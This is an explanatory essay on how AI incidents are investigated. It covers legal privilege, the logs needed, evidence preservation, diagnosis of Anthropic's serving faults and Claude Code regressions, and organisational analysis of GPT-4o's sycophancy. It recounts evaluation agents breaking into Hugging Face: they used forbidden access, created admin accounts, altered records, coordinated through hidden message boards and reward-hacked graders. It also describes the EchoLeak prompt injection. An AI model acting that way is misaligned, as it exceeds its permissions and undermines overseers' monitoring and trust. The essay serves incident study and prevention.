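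OpenAI published a detailed account with a list of repairs, which many of the lawyers in the study would have discouraged. The account gives much less detail about who decided what between May and July. This could be because of legal caution or because the review of OpenAI's response was unfinished.

Some companies avoid the conflict by running two investigations. The Circuit Rider describes companies that hired one consultant to help with repairs and another, kept separate from the first, to work with their lawyers. Courts upheld privilege in three such cases, including one involving the retailer Target. In all three, the lawyers' consultants kept their work from the company's incident response team. Most of the lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed said that companies rarely run two investigations to protect privilege. A second investigation is expensive, and at an AI developer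 it would also require scarce specialists and further restrict information sharing between teams.

A cheaper approach is for investigators to write up the timeline, technical causes and repairs as an ordinary business document, while lawyers assess the company's liability in a separate one. A court may well order the company to hand over the investigators' document, and the company has to accept that risk so that its engineers can learn from the incident. Schwarcz and colleagues propose reducing the risk by changing the law. The law would protect material produced in responding to an incident, whether or not a lawyer was involved, and in return require companies to disclose specified evidence and analysis.

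### The records an investigator needs

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) start with the possible causes of an incident and work out which records would help an investigator tell them apart. Some causes lie in how the developer built the system, such as its training data, and others in the circumstances, such as an unclear task or a faulty tool. The agent may also overlook information, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out a sound plan wrongly. The researchers call these mistakes cognitive errors, without assuming that an agent thinks as a person does.

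They group the records under three headings:

- Activity logs cover everything that went into and came out of the model and the software around it, including the reasoning text, with times and identifiers.
- System documentation and access cover the exact version and settings, how the developer trained the model and what changed between versions. In severe cases they include use of the model itself, so that investigators can rerun the event.
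- Information on tools covers which tools the agent could use, their versions and permissions, their state before and after, and any errors.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, that let a malicious email extract confidential data. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues had only public information, not the internal records, so they could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for a trusted request or had recognized them as malicious and complied anyway. The two failures may need different fixes. The reasoning text would help distinguish them, although a model's stated reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer.

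The table adds two kinds of record to theirs: outside experts' findings and staff decisions. Its second column is approximate because companies assign these records differently.

| Record | Team that usually holds it | Reason for withholding it | Workable substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of training and test runs | Training research, evaluation | The reasoning text can reveal how the company trains its models | Full reading on the company's premises, with paraphrases in anything published |
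| Users' conversations | Product and privacy staff | Personal data | Redacted logs with anonymous identifiers |
| Changes to the model and its training | Training research | The project is compartmented | A dated list of changes without project names, and a researcher to answer questions |
| The model version involved | Research, with security | It could cause harm again, or someone could steal it | Supervised runs in an isolated environment |
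| Network, login and server logs | Security, infrastructure | They reveal the company's defences | An extract for the affected systems and dates |
| Tool versions, permissions and errors | Infrastructure | A supplier's confidentiality terms | Archived public manuals and a saved copy of the settings |
| Outside experts' findings | Legal | Privilege | A separate factual timeline |
| Who knew what, and who decided | On-call staff and managers | Fear of blame, legal exposure | Handover notes and interviews |

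Ezell and colleagues focus on the agent, so their three groups do not include records of staff decisions. But in the Hugging Face incident, the hardest thing for outsiders to reconstruct is why the May and June warnings did not reach the leaders of incident response, and agent transcripts would not show that.

Privacy controls can keep records from a company's own engineers as well as from outsiders. In 2025, Anthropic's controls limited which conversations with Claude its engineers could examine. Redacted records help investigators only if they still show what went wrong.

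Extracts have a similar weakness, because the team that makes one chooses what goes into it. METR's researchers could request data from OpenAI but not search its systems directly. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by looking for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, by taking every run in the relevant week that matched a simple search for the main message board. METR expanded and revised its report substantially as it received more data. On their last visit, its researchers also learned that a term they had taken for a phase of a project was an agent's name, usually that of an agent that had organised much of the work.

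To make compartments easier to search, a company can clear a few investigators for every project in advance, which is simple but gives them an unusually broad view of its secrets. Or each compartment can appoint someone to search its records for the investigators, who should write the search terms themselves and check a sample of the records the search left out. METR did something similar with the contents of the package store. It worked directly with about 1.2 million entries and, with an OpenAI researcher, examined the other 18.8 million to confirm that they did not look like deliberate messages.

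Records also expire. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete activity logs for a set period, and keep them longer when an incident needs investigation. They cite the example of Anthropic, which at the time kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers had agreements under which Anthropic stored nothing by default.

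A 30-day limit on keeping OpenAI's internal logs would have been too short for the Hugging Face incident. An inquiry opened on July 19 would have had logs only from June 19 onward, which would have covered the June 27 alert but not the sighting in late May. OpenAI evidently kept some records for longer, since it later found the stray file of April 20. The first person to report an anomaly should be able to stop the deletion of related records, even if nobody has yet called it an incident.

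### Stopping the damage without losing the evidence

Stopping an incident quickly can destroy the evidence needed to explain it. Wiping a compromised computer and reinstalling its software removes both the intruder and the traces of what the intruder did. Leaving the machine running preserves the traces, but the intruder may keep working. Responders can often disconnect the machine and copy its storage before cleaning it.

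OpenAI's responders did this with the package store on July 5. When they removed the files that agents had kept on an outside service, they also preserved copies. If they had deleted the files without copying them, they might have found the Hugging Face credentials later or not at all.

During the clean-up, responders also removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, disabled 311 sections of the store used for messages, wiped the servers they knew were compromised and began rebuilding the systems around them. When OpenAI described this work, it did not say whether it had copied the servers first. The messages survived because someone collected a copy on July 20. By then, agents had held administrative control over the system that ran the store, so METR could not rule out that they had edited the messages, though it considered this unlikely.

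By July 25, OpenAI had also restricted access to the weights of the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. It had stopped all training and use of the model too. METR could not query it, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not use it either. So nobody could rerun the model with one condition changed, such as giving it a solvable task or removing the message board, to see whether it would behave differently.

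This was a reasonable precaution in July, because OpenAI had only recently cleared agents from its own network. The drawback is that results from tests on other models may not apply to this one. OpenAI reported that the tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when a model runs with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT, but it did not name the model it tested. OpenAI kept the weights in restricted storage, so it could still let a few people run the model on machines with no outside connection.

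Other gaps had nothing to do with the clean-up. The transcripts that OpenAI gave METR recorded roughly when each run started and ended but not when the agent took each action. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times within the limits on time and computing power. METR estimated them and checked its method against the exact times of 20 actions that OpenAI retrieved. The estimates are good enough to chart the growth of the attack over days, but less useful for matching an action to a line in a network log or establishing which of two agents had an idea first.

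Most of the transcripts were also missing some activity, partly because the agents' working environments sometimes reset and wiped the most recent part of the record. METR estimated the loss by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that produced each one. It concluded that its transcripts captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board from July 7 to 13. It could not explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment around the start of July 12. About 7% of the transcripts that METR reviewed contained records that the agents had altered, whereas OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts to alter records that it observed had affected the logs available to its monitors.

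Preserving the records more carefully in July would not have filled these gaps, because the missing information was either never in the transcripts or already lost. Developers have to prevent such gaps before an incident by recording the time of every action and copying each transcript, as it is written, to storage that the agents cannot reach. Investigators can then compare the copy with the original transcript, and both with the network logs.

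Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so METR's three investigators could not read them all. They gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the incident. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. METR also found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. METR saw no sign of deliberate deception but was not confident that it would have noticed any.

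METR judged that it could not have covered so much material in the time without AI help. A developer investigating its own agents has the same problem. It can reduce the risk of relying on AI by having a model from another family analyse the same transcripts and having people read a random sample in full. Using another company's model would mean sending transcripts outside, which would bring back the secrecy problem unless the model could run on the developer's own machines. Hugging Face's security team ran its model this way when it analysed the attack.

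## Finding the technical cause

With the records in hand, investigators try to establish what in the system produced the failure. Engineers usually work through five steps:

1. Reproduce the failure. Ordinary software usually gives the same output for the same input, but a language model picks its words partly at random, so one bad answer proves little. Investigators have to reproduce a rate, such as 40 bad answers in 1,000 attempts at a prompt where a healthy system gives 10.
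2. Find what changed. Investigators list the changes to the model, the software, the settings and the traffic before the trouble began. This is cheap and often enough, but it misleads when a fault has lain dormant until an unrelated change set it off.
3. Split the affected cases by server, version and setting. If the failures cluster in one group, the cause is probably something that only this group has.
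4. Undo one change at a time. If the failures stop when engineers reverse a change and return when they restore it, the change almost certainly contributed. If engineers reverse two changes at once, they can't tell which one mattered.
5. Predict what the repair should do, and by how much, before installing it. If the failures then fall by much less than predicted, or also fall where the repair does not apply, the diagnosis is probably wrong or incomplete.

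Engineers find associations, or things that occur together, by comparing dates and splitting cases. They intervene when they undo a change, altering the suspected cause and watching the effect. Anthropic could undo the changes behind its 2025 serving faults. OpenAI could not undo the training of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so its explanation of their behaviour rests mostly on associations.

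### Three faults at once

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), staff could not at first tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and they did not start investigating until late August. They found three separate faults.

| Fault | Began | What went wrong | Where | Repair |
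|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | August 5 | Short requests went to servers set up for a coming feature, very long inputs | Claude Sonnet 4, mostly on Anthropic's own service | Corrected routing, from September 4 |
| Corrupted output | August 25 | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, on TPUs (Google's AI chips) | Change reversed on September 2 |
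| Compiler fault | August 25 or 26 (Anthropic gives both dates) | The likeliest next token could drop out of consideration | Haiku 3.5 for certain, perhaps Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, also on TPUs | Change reversed from September 4 |

The misrouting initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29 Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across servers, and the misrouted share rose to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

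This made it hard to find what had changed. Complaints jumped on August 29, but staff did not immediately connect them with such an ordinary adjustment. The adjustment had only magnified a routing error that was more than three weeks old, so an engineer who reversed the adjustment would have seen complaints fall and might have closed the case with the error still in place.

Splitting the cases into groups was also hard at first, because the three faults affected different models on different dates. The two TPU faults also did not affect Claude on Amazon's and Google's clouds. Any pattern an engineer proposed would have had exceptions, so the problem looked to Anthropic's staff like random, inconsistent degradation.

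The compiler fault was the hardest to diagnose, partly because an earlier repair had hidden it. A compiler translates engineers' code into instructions for a chip. In December 2024 engineers noticed that Claude sometimes dropped the most likely token on TPUs when it was set to always choose that token, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to rounding. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to the more precise 32-bit format, so different steps could rank different tokens highest.

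In August 2025 the engineers fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, believing they had dealt with the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a second fault, in a shortcut that finds the most probable tokens quickly. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together.

This fault was difficult to reproduce. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the behaviour changed when engineers switched on their debugging tools. They eventually reduced the fault to a short piece of code that ran correctly on ordinary processors but incorrectly on TPUs, and passed it to the engineers who had developed the shortcut. The code let people study the fault without running Claude or seeing anyone's conversation. Anthropic then switched to the exact calculation, which was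 slightly less efficient.

The engineers might have caught the fault earlier if they had written down a prediction and tested it. If the rounding mismatch had been the whole cause, the corrected code should have given the same results with and without the workaround, on every model and at every batch size. Checking every combination would have taken a lot of compute, but they could have checked a sample before removing the workaround.

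The rollbacks were interventions, but some were more useful than others for finding the cause. Engineers had observed the compiler fault on Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change behind it. They reversed the same change on Opus 3 because user reports were compatible with the fault, and on Sonnet 4 as a precaution, after extensive investigation failed to reproduce the fault there. It is therefore not known whether the fault ever harmed Sonnet 4's answers. Sonnet 4 also received two other fixes, on September 2 and 4, so a fall in complaints that week would not have shown how much each fix had helped.

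Anthropic kept a public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025). On September 12, staff wrote that Opus 3 was also affected, and ten minutes later they wrote that they had found and mitigated every cause. They closed the incident five days later. The postmortem gives no measure of quality before and after the repairs, so outsiders cannot check how large the improvement was.

### Why the tests missed them

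Before a change reaches everyone, Anthropic's engineers normally run benchmarks and safety tests, check some answers by hand and release the change to a small "canary" group. These checks missed the problems users were reporting. Anthropic said this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task can still succeed. It also admitted to relying too heavily on noisy evaluations.

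Averaging makes the noise problem much worse. Suppose a test compares the pass rate of a healthy system, p, with that of the current one, and engineers want to notice a fall of d. Accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real fall, they need about this many independent samples in each group:

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

(The 16 comes from those two standards: 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² is 15.7.)

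Anthropic did not publish how much worse the misrouted answers were. Suppose, for illustration, that requests pass 90% of the time on a healthy system and 60% of the time when misrouted. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the average pass rate falls by 0.8% of 30 percentage points, or 0.24 points, and the formula gives 16 × 0.09 / 0.0024², which is 250,000 samples per group. The table repeats this calculation for the shares of misrouted requests Anthropic reported.

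| Requests tested | Share misrouted | Average pass rate | Samples needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, upper limit | 0.0004% | Just under 90% | About a trillion |
| Amazon's cloud, at the peak | 0.18% | 89.95% | About 4.9 million |
| Sonnet 4 from August 5 | 0.8% | 89.76% | 250,000 |
| Sonnet 4 in the worst hour | 16% | 85.2% | 625 |
| Misrouted requests only | 100% | 60% | About 33 |

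(The last row sets p at 75%, midway between the two pass rates, because the approximation is poor for so large a fall.)

The number of samples needed falls with the square of the misrouted share, because the formula squares d. When the share grew twentyfold, the number needed fell 400-fold. In early August the fault was practically undetectable by any test of average quality, but by August 31 a modest test at the right hour could have found it. Comparing the two kinds of server directly would have taken only a few dozen samples from each at any point, but an engineer would first have had to suspect the servers.

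These figures are probably optimistic. If misrouting caused a 10-point drop instead of a 30-point drop, every number except the last would be nine times as large. Follow-up messages also tended to go to the same server, so many samples from one conversation would have provided little more information than a single sample. Running identical prompts on both systems would reduce the numbers somewhat.

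Testing for a specific symptom can take far less work than testing for quality. A healthy model almost never puts Thai characters into an English answer, so even one is suspicious. If the corruption had affected one answer in 1,000 (another invented rate), a search of 3,000 answers would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one case. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. Somebody has to know the symptom beforehand, so engineers still need broad tests for faults nobody has anticipated.

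Privacy controls made it harder to reproduce the faults and to split the cases. Engineers could see little beyond what users submitted as feedback, so their evidence came largely from people who had noticed a problem and reported it. Users who got subtly worse answers may not have noticed or reported them. Anthropic said it would build tools for investigating users' reports while keeping the privacy protections. A log of the server, model version and settings used for each request, without the request's text, would also help. Engineers could then run their own test prompts on each combination and compare the results.

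Anthropic also promised evaluations that distinguish more reliably between working and broken versions of the system, and continuous quality tests on the servers that users reach. Continuous tests on live servers are more likely to catch a fault like the misrouting, but if the engineers average the results over all servers, a fault that affects 0.8% of requests will still be very hard to see.

### The Claude Code complaints of 2026

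Within six months of the postmortem, users were complaining again, this time mostly about Claude Code. Fortune (2026) reported that an AI executive at the chip company AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", that some customers had cancelled, and that others felt "gaslit" by the company's replies. In April Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes, in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*:

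- On March 4 it lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before acting, from high to medium, because long waits had made the program seem frozen. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26 it released a change meant to discard old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session left idle for more than an hour. A bug discarded it again on every later turn, so Claude lost track of why it had done things. Engineers fixed the bug on April 10.
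- On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request, that limited the length of answers. Engineers removed the line on April 20.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were based on real problems, but that the faults were in the harness (the software that runs a model and connects it to tools) rather than in the models.

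As in 2025, three overlapping changes affected different users on different dates and together looked like broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its staff's use of the tool nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments also made the memory bug hard to reproduce at first, much as something unrelated had hidden a fault in 2025. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other, a change in how the program displays the model's thinking, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version.

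The gap between Anthropic's tests and its users' experience returned in 2026, but in a different part of the system. The earlier repairs were aimed at faults in serving the model, while the 2026 faults came from changes to the product, two of which worked as designed. In 2026 the company could confirm immediately that the systems serving the model were unaffected, which it could not do in August 2025. The new tests may be the reason, but Anthropic did not say so.

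Those two changes had passed tests beforehand. Internal testing had suggested that medium effort reduced intelligence slightly and waiting time a lot, but engineers misjudged how users would weigh that loss against the shorter wait, which a benchmark can't measure. Engineers had also tested the length limit for several weeks without seeing any decline. The limit did lower measurable quality, but they found this only when they ran a broader set of evaluations during the investigation.

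They found it by ablation, removing lines from the system prompt one part at a time and rerunning the evaluations to measure the difference. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If that meant three percentage points from a pass rate of 70%, detecting it would take about 3,700 samples per group by the formula above. Testing many lines also produces false alarms, since about one harmless line in twenty will look harmful by chance at the usual significance threshold. Seeing the same drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation.

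Anthropic found that the length limit hurt coding quality in combination with other changes to the prompt. An engineer who tested the line in an otherwise empty prompt might have missed the problem, whereas removing it from the full prompt would have revealed it.

Engineers also ran the code containing the memory bug through Anthropic's automated reviewer again. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not. The bug was where three components met, and several human and automated reviews had missed it. This retrospective test is encouraging but easy, because the engineers already knew the code contained a bug. Judging whether the reviewer would have helped in March also requires knowing how often it objects to correct code.

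### Why OpenAI's agents turned to forbidden routes

Anthropic had specific changes to reverse. At OpenAI, the possible causes included the evaluation's tasks, the time agents had to work on them, the influence of other agents, the models' training, and the safeguards OpenAI had left off.

OpenAI's first account, *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*, described a model searching for secret information that it could use to cheat the evaluation. But by late August, OpenAI had found that most of the agents already had the expected answers. They continued because they assumed that a grader would also check whether they had solved the task in the intended way, and some kept working on Hugging Face for days after finding the right answer. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the extra work did not improve their scores.

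METR reached a similar conclusion about the scorer. It had an AI agent label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour for joining. The labels included an interest in the scorer for 97 agents and an interest in solutions or other agents' records for 89. The main motive was labeled as understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. METR had no time to check the labels carefully, and OpenAI drew partly on METR's work for its own report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent investigations would be.

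Task difficulty is the clearest pattern in the evidence. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22%) across many attempts. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

Dividing each share by the number of tasks in its group gives 93 / 198 = 0.47 for the unsolved tasks and 7 / 700 = 0.01 for the rest, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up. This assumes that OpenAI counted each task once and gave every task about the same number of attempts. If it counted each task once, the board covered at most about 213 tasks, about 15 of which some model had solved. If it counted every mention, the ratio measures how often agents mentioned a task, and could reflect a few agents that did so very often.

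Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) presented the difficulty of the tasks as the apparent motive for cheating. That is plausible, but the 93% figure is an association. Agents stop when they solve their tasks, so those with unsolved tasks run longer and have more time to come across the message board. They might have turned to the board because their tasks were hopeless, or because they were still running when it appeared. OpenAI should remove hopeless tasks or teach models to stop if the first explanation is right, and limit how long agents run if the second is.

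Unsolved tasks are also not the same as impossible ones. According to METR, the evaluation's creators estimated that 30–40% of the tasks, or roughly 270 to 360, cannot be solved by the intended method. That is well above OpenAI's 198, but both figures may be right. OpenAI's grader did not check the method, so it would have counted an impossible task as solved if a model got the right answer some other way. Some of the remaining 7% may therefore have been impossible too.

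Individual transcripts give limited evidence about the order of events. The agent that founded the main message board had concluded that its task was impossible by the time it first asked other agents for help. But about seven hours before that request, it had found a way to write to the shared package store, and it had been probing the store since. METR did not date the agent's conclusion precisely, so the transcript does not show whether the agent reached it before the probing began.

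The evidence about working time is somewhat stronger. OpenAI set different limits on how much agents could reason, in some cases far above what its products allow, and agents with higher limits were more likely to take part in the message board. Because OpenAI set these limits itself, the comparison is close to an experiment. It would be one only if agents with different limits had the same mix of tasks, and OpenAI did not say whether they did.

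OpenAI also looked for the origins of the behaviour in training. Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model is reward hacking when it earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. In one case, an agent had to recreate software that it could test but not see. It obtained the hidden original, copied it and received a high score. Another agent had to set the time on a post through a page that had no option to do so. It took control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded.

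Researchers then used automated monitors to search transcripts from the training of the research model that drove the incident. Over part of one training run, agents increasingly probed the systems around them in ways that went outside their tasks. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those sharing data, rose sharply.

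OpenAI had tuned its monitors with hindsight to recognise this behaviour. That would raise the count, but would not by itself produce an increase from early to late transcripts if the same monitors read both. The increase could mean that reward taught the model to look for forbidden routes. It could also mean that the model became more capable and succeeded at things it had tried and failed to do before, or that later tasks were harder or more often broken. OpenAI noted that probing was most common when tools or internet access were missing or faulty. Researchers could test this by disabling tools in a random selection of training tasks and comparing how often agents probe with and without them.

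OpenAI believes the messages arose because it trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and they generalised from this to improvised channels. Once on the board, agents also took goals from one another. One agent considered that it had no authority to act against Hugging Face, but went ahead when another agent told it to go and set a six-minute deadline. Other agents read the same board and refused to join. Two agents with similar instructions behaved very differently, which suggests that chance or the particular messages they saw affected their decisions.

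The clearest intervention came after the incident, when OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure outside its task while working on the same evaluation. OpenAI ran the test with the short, general instructions used for research models, then with a product's harness and system prompt. In preliminary experiments, the product's setup could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI attributed this setup to ChatGPT in one place and to Codex, its programming tool, in another.

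This is strong evidence that a model's surroundings affect how often it breaks out of bounds, which is good news for customers. But the comparison changed the harness and the instructions together, so it cannot separate their effects or show where the tendency came from. A milder case shows the difference between reducing a behavior and finding its source. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company's models had started mentioning goblins and gremlins. Mentions fell in one version of GPT-5.4 after OpenAI retired an optional personality called "Nerdy". GPT-5.5 never had that personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often, because its training had begun before OpenAI found what in the training process caused the habit.

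OpenAI also ran its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky actions, on transcripts from the incident. The system flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. This test doesn't show what caused those actions or what the agents would have done next if the system had blocked them.

### The missing experiment

Two experiments would come closer to finding a cause. The simpler one is the rerun, which hasn't been possible because OpenAI locked the research model. The other would randomly assign agents to solvable or unsolvable tasks, with or without a message board, to separate the effect of unsolvable tasks from the effect of contact with other agents.

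The other experiment concerns training, which METR's investigation did not cover and OpenAI examined only in retrospect. Researchers would start from a copy of a model saved before the probing increased and train it further in two ways. One branch would repeat the original training. The other would repair the broken tasks and give no reward for successes gained by going out of bounds. They would then run the same evaluation, with the same bare instructions, on both resulting models.

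If reward taught the model to probe, the repaired branch should probe much less. If both branches probe equally, something else caused the probing, perhaps the training for persistence on long tasks or what the model had already learned. Researchers would need several runs of each branch, since identical training runs can produce different models. To test OpenAI's theory about the messages, they could add a third branch that keeps the original tasks but leaves out training with the collaboration tool.

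The experiment would be expensive and would mean deliberately producing a model that tends to break out of its limits. Smaller models would be cheaper and easier to contain, but they might be too weak to show the behaviour.

OpenAI, by contrast, plans to introduce several measures together. It is adding graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task or stopping safely, new training to distrust unauthorised instructions, and practice at staying within permissions over long tasks. Its plan also lists more safety material in early training and thresholds for intervening during a run. Combining these measures is sensible for a company that wants its next model to be safe, but if that model behaves better, OpenAI will not know which measure was responsible or which ones it could drop without harm. It could find out by training smaller models with one measure left out at a time, much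 as Anthropic's engineers removed lines of a prompt one at a time.

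## Finding the organisational cause without settling for blame

Even if OpenAI ran both experiments and found exactly which rewards had taught its agents to probe, it would still have to explain why people set those rewards, why they gave agents tasks that no model had solved, and why they resumed the evaluation on July 7. People also choose the tests a model must pass, the passing score and the release date. If engineers repair a faulty reward but leave these choices unchanged, the same choices can let a different fault through.

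### The trouble with a single root cause

Many organisations look for such reasons through root cause analysis, a family of methods for working out how and why an incident happened. In one popular version, the "five whys", people keep asking why until they reach a basic cause. Hospitals borrowed these methods from aviation and nuclear power. In *The problem with root cause analysis*, patient-safety researchers argue that the name encourages people to look for one cause, and that timelines and the five whys push them towards a single line of events. Investigators may then stop at a cause that suits everyone and leave out the ones their organisation thinks it cannot fix.

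The researchers describe a hospital where staff put the wrong lens into a patient's eye during a routine cataract operation. The inquiry found that two lenses had been in the room and that a double check had failed. The hospital wrote a protocol stressing the surgeon's personal responsibility for choosing the lens, planned training and a poster, and improved its paperwork. A year later, another surgeon there chose and implanted the wrong lens. The hospital had mostly asked its staff to be more careful, so patients' safety still depended on nobody making a mistake.

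MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* calls the trap of settling on a root cause "root cause seduction", because having one gives people an illusion of control. The cause people choose also depends on their position. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, reviewed studies of this in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). People high in an organisation tended to blame accidents on workers, while people lower down tended to blame the organisation. Investigators mostly attributed near misses to technical faults, but more often blamed operators when similar events ended in losses. If the events really were alike, the outcome affected which cause investigators chose.

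Investigators can decide what to fix first without identifying a root cause. Leveson, following the injury researcher William Haddon, ranks the repairs instead of the causes. She recommends that engineers start with factors that they control, that are easiest to change, and whose correction would prevent large classes of accidents. Whether a condition was the root cause or a contributing one matters to lawyers, but it doesn't help anyone choose a repair.

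### CAST, step by step

Leveson's alternative is CAST, short for Causal Analysis based on STAMP, her model of accidents. It treats an accident as a failure of control rather than a chain of broken parts. The people, teams and machines that keep a system within safe limits form its control structure, in which each level gives instructions to the one below and gets feedback from it. People act on their own understanding of the system, and if that understanding is wrong, an accident can happen even though every part works as designed.

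The MIT lecture notes apply the method to Comair Flight 5191, which took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006 and crashed, killing 49 of the 50 people on board. Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot, did the original analysis. Leveson's nine steps, which investigators need not finish in order, work out as follows:

1. Define the system and the hazard, in this case an aircraft on the wrong runway.
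2. State the constraint that should have held: no aircraft takes off from the wrong runway.
3. Map the control structure, with each part's duties and the feedback it gets. At Lexington it ran from the crew through the airline, the control tower and the airport to the chart maker and the federal regulator.
4. Set out the events just before the loss.
5. Examine the physical system. Nothing on the aircraft had failed, but the runway was too short for it.
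6. Move up the structure and ask why each level allowed the problem below it. For every decision, establish what people knew, what they lacked, what pressures they were under and what they wrongly believed. The pilots were short of sleep, it was dark, and their chart did not show that the route to the runway had changed.
7. Look for failures of communication between the parts. The airport had faxed a notice to the airline, which left it out of the crew's papers and trusted the tower's recorded broadcast to pass on such notices. The broadcast did not include them all.
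8. Trace how the controls weakened over time. One controller was doing two jobs in the tower, and requests for more staff had got nowhere.
9. Recommend changes.

A finding of pilot error would have been accurate, since the crew did not check their compass heading against the runway's and had been chatting when the rules required silence. But if the investigation had stopped there, the next crew would have had the same chart and no notice.

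A CAST analysis could continue indefinitely, because every level of the structure has another above it. Leveson advises starting at the bottom and adding a part of the structure only when it helps explain a control that has already proved inadequate. There is little evidence yet that CAST prevents more accidents than rival methods, and *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) says that scientific evaluations are only beginning. The best comparison it cites tested a related method, used to find hazards before an accident, on one system at a fertiliser plant. Experts using the industry's usual method had proposed 436 actions there but missed a valve requirement that later contributed to a fire. For now, the case for CAST rests mainly on the questions it prompts investigators to ask.

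### How a flattering model passed its tests

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in 2025 suits this kind of analysis because no single check clearly broke down. The company released the update over April 24 and 25. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that ChatGPT was flattering people and sometimes fuelling their anger or urging them to act on impulse. Staff changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

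OpenAI published two explanations of the technical cause of GPT‑4o's flattery, usually called sycophancy. In the first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it described several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

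The company first disclosed in May that some of its own testers had been uneasy before the release. Anyone who read only the April post would have concluded that the fault was in training.

| Check before release | What it measured | Result | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, usefulness | Generally good | None tracked sycophancy |
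| A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it | It counted approval, and flattery wins approval |
| Expert testers | Their own sense of how the model behaves | Some said it "felt" slightly off | The company treated this as subjective |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | OpenAI reported no objection | They rarely blocked a release over the model's own misbehaviour |

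Training and the A/B test both relied on users' approval, so the test was not an independent check. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on those ratings learns to flatter and then does well in a test that counts the same ratings. Leveson notes that a shared weakness like this can defeat redundancy in physical equipment. A larger A/B test with the same measures would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

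### Who weighed the results

OpenAI wrote that "we" decided to launch because of positive signals from users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. Staff had narrowed many candidates to a handful. The one they came to call HH stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, said that HH felt off. Neither account names the person who made the final decision.

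The accounts also differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI said nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, where some experts were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be right if the team discussed sycophancy there but recorded only a vague unease in the test results. An investigator could settle this by reading the channel and checking who belonged to it. If the people who approved the launch were members, they had a specific warning. Otherwise the warning lost its detail before it reached them, as happened with some of the messages about OpenAI's agents in 2026.

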